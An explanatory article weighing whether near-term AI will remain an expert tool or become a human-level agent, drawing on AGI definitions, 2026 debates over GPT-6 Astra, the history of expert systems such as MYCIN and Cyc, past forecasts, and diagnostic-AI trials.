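# Will near-term AI remain an expert tool, or become a human-level agent?

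## What would count as a tool, and what as a human-level agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks that people use intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing software. Researchers have long disagreed about how far such programs will get. One common forecast is that in the near term, up to about 2030, AI will be very useful, even expert within limits, but unable to stand in for a person. People who make this forecast usually say AI lacks common sense in perception (the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that people use without stating it), real understanding of language, and the ability to act on large amounts of changing, incomplete information.

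In its strongest form the forecast joins three claims:

1. AI will be useful, to the point of matching specialists on particular kinds of task.
2. AI will not be equivalent to a person. No employer could hand it a whole job and get what an experienced worker delivers.
3. The missing abilities just named are the reason.

Whether AI can replace a worker is a separate question from whether it has common sense or understanding. If AI still cannot replace an accountant in 2030, the reason may be that it lacks common sense. But it may instead be that it forgets what it worked out the day before, that it makes one error in fifty when nobody is checking, or that the law requires a human signature. In any of those cases, the prediction that AI would not replace accountants would be right, but the explanation that it lacks common sense would be wrong. A program might also do everything an accountant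 does at a computer without understanding any of it in a sense a philosopher would accept. Usefulness alone is little evidence of a human-level agent, since spreadsheets are useful and are clearly tools.

### From language model to agent

Most of the systems in dispute have at their core a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and computes what text should come next, one fragment at a time. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of writing through it while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check, such as whether a sum is correct. After training, the numbers normally stay fixed while people use the model.

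Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting the next word is a broader task than it sounds. In his view, a program has to learn a good deal about the world to predict text about it well, and once it can handle language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything more, it needs a harness, the software through which it reads files, uses programs and takes actions. The model also has a context window, the limited amount of text and images it can take into account at once.

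For example, an online shop might charge customers twice when they enter a discount code. A programmer describes the problem and starts an agent. The harness puts the description into the context window, along with a list of permitted actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a program. The model writes out a choice, such as running the shop's automatic tests. The harness runs them and adds the result, one failed test in the payment code, to the context window. Based on that result, the model opens the payment file, changes two lines and reruns the tests, which show that the double charge is gone but refunds no longer work. It then undoes part of the change and tries something else. This cycle of observing, choosing and acting continues until the tests pass, the budget runs out or the model stops to ask the programmer a question.

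Over a long job the context window fills up and the harness has to drop or condense older material, so the agent should write down anything it will need later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that plain written notes have worked much better than people would have expected two years earlier. The choice of harness can also greatly affect performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when it kept only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning.

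So the same model can be part of a tool or an agent. A tool responds to a person's request, and a person checks its output before it takes effect. If the programmer had pasted the payment code into a chat window, read the suggested fix and typed it in herself, she would have been using a tool. An agent pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next.

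An expert tool matches or beats specialists on a bounded kind of task but cannot do their whole job. A human-level agent can do nearly any work an experienced person can do at a computer, to the same standard and with no more supervision. Neither term means quite the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed label for AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score can overstate or understate a system's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. The article also warns that a capable test-taker may fail because the format is unfamiliar.

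### Breadth, level and autonomy

The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI, which measure very different things. Alan Turing's 1950 test is whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in any kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without a bug.

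Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it is conscious. A system able to do a job counts even if nobody has put it to work. They don't require physical skill, but they do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.

They then separate performance from generality, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. The lowest rated level, Emerging, means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Higher levels are defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill: Competent means at least the median, Expert the 90th percentile, Exceptional the 99th, and Superhuman better than everyone. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT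 wrote short essays at the Competent level but was still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so they rated it "Emerging AGI". (Mathematics has since become one of the strongest subjects of such models.) They didn't specify how many tasks make up "most" or provide a benchmark, so nobody can look up a new model's level.

Autonomy has its own scale, with six levels. At the lowest, a person does everything. At the second, AI is a tool that takes over small sub-tasks under full human control. The next four levels are a consultant, which does substantial work only when someone calls on it; a collaborator on equal terms; an "expert" that leads while people guide it; and a fully autonomous agent. "Tool" is a narrow category here. A program that drafts a contract is a consultant on this scale, although in the ordinary sense it remains a tool as long as a lawyer requests the draft and checks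 it.

The table places four cases on all three scales. The chess rating comes from Morris and colleagues, who rate the program Stockfish as Superhuman and Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s machine, one step lower. The other ratings come from applying their scales to typical examples.

| Case | Breadth | Level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | One game | Superhuman | Chooses every move in a match; otherwise analyses positions on request |
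| Diagnostic system that reads scans | One family of medical judgements | Expert, if it matches the best tenth of specialists | Consultant: a doctor asks, checks and decides |
| Coding agent working alone for a day | Software and the documents around it | Uneven: expert on some tasks, poor on others | High within the assignment; a person sets the goal and reviews the result |
| New employee | A whole job, plus the ability to learn others | Below experienced colleagues at first, then rising | Close supervision at first, then less; knows when to ask |

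During a match, the chess program pursues a goal, acts, observes its opponent's reply and acts again, so it is fully an agent. It also plays better than any human. Only its lack of breadth keeps it from being a human-level agent.

Making the diagnostic system more accurate would only make it a better expert tool. If a hospital let it order tests and start treatment without a doctor's approval, it would gain autonomy but no medical knowledge. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that greater ability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't determine it, and that people may prefer to keep a very capable system under close control.

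The most important comparison for the forecast is between a coding agent and a new employee. On a given afternoon, the agent may well write better code. But the employee can go to a meeting, notice that the customer has asked for the wrong thing, and learn the firm's habits and remember them months later. Employers accept poor work in the first month because they expect the employee to improve.

Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and thought that full autonomy would probably require an Exceptional AGI. Coding agents were able to work unsupervised for long stretches sooner than that, but only in programming. The framework allows for this, because uneven ability could unlock autonomy on the tasks a system is good at. A long run without help is therefore weak evidence that a system can do many kinds of work.

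### The Nature commentary and its critics

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argued in an invited commentary in *Nature* that current language models already are AGI. In Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, general intelligence means abilities in many domains and strong performance in each. Chen and colleagues reject four demands as unfair: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, and superiority to humans. They rely instead on accumulating evidence in three tiers. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the middle is Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary discoveries. They hold that leading models have met the first two, and that few humans ever meet the third.

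Chen and colleagues' concessions about autonomy matter more for the forecast than their headline claim does. In passages that readers copied into the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they grant that language models do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user sets a task. They argue that intelligence does not need autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when asked. An oracle is much closer to a tool than to an employee, so someone could accept the whole commentary and still believe that AI in early 2026 was an expert tool with unusually wide expertise.

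Will Conner, a commenter on that post, thought the autonomy question deserved far more argument, because a generally intelligent system may need to be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Daniel Story pointed out what looks like an inconsistency. The commentary starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses as human-centred bias the objection that some of those tasks involve a body. Tim Maudlin argued that good output cannot be the whole criterion for intelligence, because a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent at all.

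Eryk Salvaggio replied within days in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He blames functionalism, the theory that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He argues that engineers now build systems to produce exactly the behaviour functionalists look for, so using that behaviour as proof of intelligence is circular. He prefers to say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

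The charge of circularity is strong against conversation tests, but much weaker where something outside the conversation decides the result. Salvaggio grants this for code, which either runs or doesn't, and adds that a machine behaving as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His doubts are about work in which language has to convey something real, such as a study of police brutality or comfort for a lonely person. He also says that a system can be useful without being intelligent, which is close to the forecast's first claim.

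In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. He argues that engineers know how a language model works because they built it to predict text, so we can explain its behaviour by that mechanism without appealing to understanding. But the same explanation would cover any behaviour. A language model that ran a hospital competently for a year would still be predicting text. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, also points out that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

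Much of this quarrel is about whether the word "intelligence" fits, but the forecast is about who can do the work. Maudlin did not intend the look-up table to illustrate this difference, but if anyone could build it, it would put tax advisers out of business without understanding anything.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company designed it to work directly inside software, whereas earlier models more often recommended what a person should do next. Brockman told reporters that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether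 Astra qualified.

He had been vaguer in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI.

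Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the processors on which OpenAI trained Astra. Three days after the launch, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, covers a March interview in which Huang said the same thing. In that interview, he used AGI to mean the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) notes that the September post did not mention this definition.

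On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society observes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. So it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (can a program originate something that its designers cannot account for?) and the coffee test (can a machine make coffee in a stranger's home?).

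Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 57.9% on a test of work at the command line. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It attributed OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, to a stronger internal model. Astra formalised and verified that proof, so only this work counts as evidence of Astra's own abilities.

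Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* summarizes the society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra has reached AGI. The society sorted the evidence into direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. This sorting guards against the common mistake of treating an untested ability as one the model lacks.

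### Yes, no and not yet tested

AI already counts as AGI under definitions that mainly require breadth, and some researchers said so well before Astra came out. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were AGI, and Morris and colleagues answered that breadth without reliable performance is not enough. Seven months before Astra's release, Chen and colleagues also concluded that AI had reached AGI. In September, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* found that Astra meets a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. According to Diario TI, Forrester based this finding on Astra's learning, collaboration and tool building, but its analysts admit that the learning lasts for one session, the collaboration is unreliable, and the system needs close supervision. Astra can therefore be AGI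 by Forrester's standard and still fall short of a human-level agent, since an experienced worker who needed close supervision would not stay employed for long.

Astra does not meet, or at least has not been shown to meet, definitions that require efficient learning or real independence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra passed its test, but ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because the test consists of small, rule-bound games, whereas the world is open-ended. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, would expect a truly intelligent system to be far more compact and to have been trained on far less text. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, which fits the description of an expert tool.

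The standard in OpenAI's charter is awkward to use because it is the company's own. Business Standard splits it into breadth and autonomy, and judges that Astra moves further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. But Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires automating a whole workflow. These scores don't show that it outperforms people at most paid work.

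Several standards had not been properly tested. No one had yet built a billion-dollar business with one person and a model, or with an agent alone, so Huang's March criterion remained "a hypothetical", as an analyst put it to Fortune. The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues still lacked an agreed benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor from Google, begins to supply one by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its scheme from the theory behind human intelligence tests and profiles the older GPT-4 and GPT-5. Marcus, replying to Huang, pointed to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

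The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because the G stands for "general". The employment test on the AGI Society's list, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, comes close to a single test for the narrower matter of replacing people at work. It would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

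## Why did researchers expect AI to stay a set of expert tools?

The idea of AI as an expert within narrow limits comes largely from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs applied if-then rules to the facts of a case. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote the rules by hand. They kept the rules separate from the general procedure for applying them, so the same procedure could in principle run on rules about infections, mineral deposits or computer parts.

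### MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Doctors often have to start antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from partial evidence. One of its roughly 500 rules applied when the patient had primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood that have not spread from a known infection elsewhere), the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism had probably entered through the gut. MYCIN treated this combination as evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium.

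MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it needed the organism's identity, so it looked up every rule that concluded with an identity and checked whether that rule's conditions held. It used other rules to settle each condition and, if none could, displayed a question for the doctor.

Suppose the doctor is certain of the bacteraemia and the culture site, but only 0.8 certain that the organism came through the gut. MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest condition, 0.8, and multiplied it by the rule's own 0.7, giving *Bacteroides* a score of 0.56. Another rule gave *Bacteroides* 0.6 if the organism was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and gave a negative result on a standard stain. If the laboratory reported all three, the new evidence removed 0.6 of the remaining doubt, raising the score to 0.56 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82. After running every relevant rule, MYCIN listed the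 organisms too likely to ignore and searched for a small set of drugs that covered them all, allowing for the patient's allergies. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had asked for a fact, it printed the rule it was working on.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a trial of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. For each of ten meningitis cases, they collected treatment plans from MYCIN and nine human sources: five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists then rated every plan without knowing who or what had produced it. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%.

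MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the trial shows little more than that it equalled the specialists. That was still remarkable for a program with 500 rules. But no hospital used it to treat patients, for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, few wards had a computer, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a bad recommendation.

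### Rusty cars and cholera

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described a different problem in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). Given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN had recommended two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before then. MYCIN had rules about organisms and drugs, but none about what a patient is, what a hospital is for or what it means to die. McCarthy thought MYCIN could still be useful, because the doctor using it knew those things.

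Engineers call such systems brittle because they work well inside their field but fail absurdly just outside it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who spent most of his career on the problem, liked to describe a skin-disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. The rules in such programs came from interviews with specialists, and neither a dermatologist nor an interviewer would think to mention that the patient should be a living person. The rules therefore contained specialist knowledge but not common knowledge, so adding more dermatology would not have fixed the measles diagnosis.

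Even AI systems limited to a narrow field were hard to keep up to date. The Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to configure computer orders. It saved the company millions of dollars a year, but engineers had to revise about half the system's rules annually as the products changed.

### Cyc

Lenat decided to write down the common knowledge too. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to state everyday facts in a formal logical language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. His staff would take a sentence from a newspaper or an encyclopedia and ask what its writer had assumed the reader already knew. They recorded, for example, that people have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart. Because general statements often contradict each other (vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire), the team divided the entries into internally consistent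 contexts.

The work turned up surprising gaps. In one often-told episode, Cyc had the facts that people contain no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It treated Fred and the razor as a single thing with electrical parts, and generated the question of whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

Lenat expected the main effort to take about ten years. By then, he hoped, Cyc would know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest itself. More than three decades and over a thousand person-years later, it held roughly 25 million entries and people were still adding to it. The project was meant to overcome the narrowness of expert tools, but it mostly produced more of them. Companies and government agencies had paid for applications, such as finding suitable patients for medical research. But when Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus reviewed research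 on common sense in 2015, they could find no published systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

Cyc is good evidence that people can't easily write common sense down, but much weaker evidence that machines can't acquire it, because Lenat's team tested only one way of giving it to a machine. Language models get whatever common sense they have from training on text.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

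The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this sort of trouble long before Cyc, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). One of his examples was how far away to stand from someone during a conversation. People adjust the distance for a stranger, a friend, a noisy room or a bad cold without having learned how from a list.

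If a programmer tries to write the list anyway, each rule holds only in certain situations, so the program needs another rule to recognise those situations, and that rule has its own exceptions. Dreyfus argued that this regress never ends for a system that has only rules, and that people escape it because they are already in a situation, with a body, needs and an upbringing that make some things stand out and leave the rest unnoticed. On this view, everyday know-how is a skill rather than a very large collection of facts, so Lenat could not have captured it by entering more facts.

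In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended the argument to specialists. They held that beginners follow rules, but experts respond to a case based on its resemblance to thousands they have seen. When interviewers ask experts for their rules, the experts recall the ones taught to beginners, so an expert system built from those rules should reach competence and then stop improving.

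MYCIN's trial counts against this prediction, since a few hundred rules did match specialists. But MYCIN and the people it was compared with all worked from a written summary, whose writer had already picked out what mattered about the patient. Dreyfus thought rules could not make that selection.

AI researchers mostly responded to Dreyfus with irritation. In a 1968 rebuttal subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, Seymour Papert of MIT complained that Dreyfus had treated the weaknesses of a few early programs as limits on computers in general. Dreyfus had been scornful about computer chess, and in 1967 he lost to an MIT program called Mac Hack. The loss embarrassed him but didn't weaken his argument, because chess has fixed rules and almost no background situation. McCarthy took the problem more seriously and worked on logics in which a conclusion can hold by default and be withdrawn when new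 facts arrive.

The best reply to the book came before it, in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as a person squeaking when pinched. Even if we can never list rules of conduct for every situation, laws may still govern how people behave, and a machine governed by laws could behave just as flexibly. A language model fits Turing's description well. It follows exact arithmetic at every step, but nobody wrote rules into it about where to stand or when to apologise.

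Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules, but his argument doesn't apply to programs that learn from examples. The Dreyfus brothers partly accepted this in the late 1980s, when neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections) became popular again. They then argued that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from its examples in the wrong ways. Experiments can test this claim about what training can achieve.

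### Springs and winters

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how AI has swung repeatedly between "AI springs", periods of bold predictions and ample funding, and "AI winters", when the predictions failed and funding fell. Expert systems drove the spring of the early 1980s. Their brittleness helped bring on the next winter, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The next spring came with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and brought promises of self-driving cars.

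Mitchell blames the overconfidence on four mistakes. People assume that success on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, which Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. They expect whatever is easy for people to be easy for machines, although the opposite is often true (known as Moravec's paradox). They describe programs with words like "reads" and "understands", and then take those words literally. And they think intelligence happens only in the brain and doesn't need a body.

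Her history explains well why forecasters in 1960 or 2016 were wrong, but it has been a weaker guide to what language models would do next. The monkey comparison made sense when each success belonged to a separate program. MYCIN diagnosed infections such as meningitis and Mac Hack played chess, but neither could do the other's task. A single language model now writes contracts, repairs software and works through diagnoses, so progress is no longer confined to one narrow task per program, whether or not it leads to a human-level agent.

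### Forecasts and what became of them

Herbert Simon made the most famous of the failed forecasts. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 the best that industry had were expert systems such as XCON.

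Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. Software that only analyzes images is an expert tool. It can't replace radiologists, who also decide which scan to do, perform procedures and talk to other doctors.

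Two cautious forecasts appeared in the same year as Hinton's. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, a project that periodically convenes a panel of researchers, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The panel expected increasingly useful applications by 2030. In the near term, it thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely, and it expected AI to take over tasks rather than whole jobs. All of this has held up so far. Agents now work for long stretches, but on goals that people set. The panel was less accurate about where AI would be useful. It thought self-driving transport would soon be commonplace and home robots much better, but both have progressed more slowly than it expected. The eight areas of life it examined did not include programming, where AI agents have advanced the most.

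A month later the US government's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report considered it very unlikely that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to a person's in the next 20 years, that is, before 2036. It did expect machines to outperform people on more and more separate tasks, and they have. To show the value of combining AI with human experts, it cited a study of cancer in lymph nodes in which an AI had an error rate of 7.5%, a pathologist 3.5%, and both together 0.5%. The prediction about broad intelligence has ten years left to run. Chen and his co-authors in *Nature* would say that it has already failed, but it still holds by the stricter standard of a human-level agent.

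Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in an essay that research on general intelligence seemed stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years before (Brooks, 2017). On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. He scored it in detail in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In mid-2026, he settled seven predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open, none of them due before 2030. The table gives a selection.

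| Prediction of January 2018 | Date given | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The field agrees on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | In the lab no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Fluent talk arrived; Brooks says he was too optimistic about lasting memory |
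| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and planned ten by the end of 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within an area of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something close, with remote human help |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | In the lab no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts |
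| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In the lab no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |

Brooks concludes that he did well and was, if anything, a little too optimistic. The record on robots supports him. But most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they fail only if a technology arrives early and count as correct if it never arrives. He also grades himself generously on the "next big thing". He had predicted something beyond deep learning, but his scorecard itself explains that language models are built on deep neural networks. He admits he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

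His verdict on Waymo depends on how he defines "driverless". He had predicted that a driverless taxi service offering ordinary, go-anywhere rides would not arrive before 2032, and in early 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like one. He declines to call it driverless because the cars can request guidance from remote staff. The distinction mattered during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and so many did so at once that they blocked junctions while they waited.

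The car industry's predictions were far less accurate than Brooks's. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions that senior executives made about self-driving cars, most of them around 2017. The deadlines for eighteen had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late.

Brooks misjudged software much more than robots. In the 2017 essay, he supported his view that general intelligence was very far off by observing that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. The observation was fair at the time, but he was wrong to take it as a sign that progress would be slow. Within about six years, language models could explain such a page, and by 2026 they were writing much of the code at the companies that make them.

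The forecast that AI would be useful but not human-level has been more accurate than every rival forecast whose date has passed. That record is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is only weak evidence about 2030. Someone who predicts each year that a dormant volcano won't erupt will also have an excellent record until it does.

### MYCIN's trial, 47 years later

Microsoft has run a modern counterpart of the MYCIN trial with the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, described in an early version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player, a doctor or an AI, reads two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full file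 and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. Each test adds to a bill, and another model grades the diagnosis against the published one.

MYCIN used fixed rules to choose its next question, whereas a player in this game has to decide what is worth finding out across all of medicine. MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the requests for mistakes.

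In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the harness, OpenAI's o3 model focused on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the harness, it considered early on which poisons a patient might find in a hospital, asked about sanitiser, and got the diagnosis right for $795. McCarthy had complained that MYCIN had no knowledge of hospitals or the people in them, and in this case that sort of everyday knowledge led to the right diagnosis.

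In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration got 85.5% of the cases right. The 21 physicians averaged 20%, but they were generalists, spent about 12 minutes on a case, and could not use search engines or other online references, which could have led them to the published answers. Microsoft gave the physicians reference materials for the version that appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In that version, MAI-DxO scored 83.2% and the physicians 36.1% on the journal cases, and 80.3% and 46.8% on 325 emergency department cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. MAI-DxO's tests also cost a half to a third as much as the physicians'.

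Most of the accuracy comes from the language model itself. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases. The harness added about four points and cut the estimated cost of $8,400 per case by roughly $3,000. It made no significant difference on the emergency cases.

Memory of the journal cases is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 2025, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on those. This check is weaker for newer models, which may have been trained on those cases. But Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 85% on the emergency cases, which come from hospital records rather than a famous journal.

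The choice of doctors for comparison matters more. The MYCIN study used five specialists in the system's own field, while the MAI-DxO study used generalists working alone on cases so hard that hospitals normally send them to specialists or teams. MAI-DxO's wider margin therefore doesn't show that it performs better than MYCIN relative to experts.

The cases also leave out much of ordinary medicine. Nori and colleagues note that no patient in the journal set is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the test can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. The emergency set is closer to routine work, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that it includes only patients who were later admitted to the hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the official diagnosis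 in 13. If the unreviewed records are similarly unreliable, a difference of a few points between two AI systems means nothing, but a 33-point lead over physicians is too big to dismiss for that reason.

The gatekeeper answers every clear question immediately and in clinical language, and it makes up a plausible result when the file doesn't cover a test. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves or are too frightened to talk, and a doctor may notice from across the room that someone looks ill. Nobody in the simulation gets worse while waiting for a scan, and nobody receives treatment, so a correct answer can't show that a patient would have done better.

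Researchers have begun to test such systems on real patients. Inc. Russia describes a study in *The Lancet*, also from October 2026, in which Google's diagnostic system AMIE took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft is preparing a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who consent will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

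## Does AI understand language and everyday situations?

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, which is why Lenat's staff combed newspaper sentences for unstated facts to enter into Cyc. For the same reason, researchers long assumed that no program could understand language without common sense. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. To understand both versions, a reader has to know that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.

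### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. In Winograd's example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or because "they" advocate violence. "They" means the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second.

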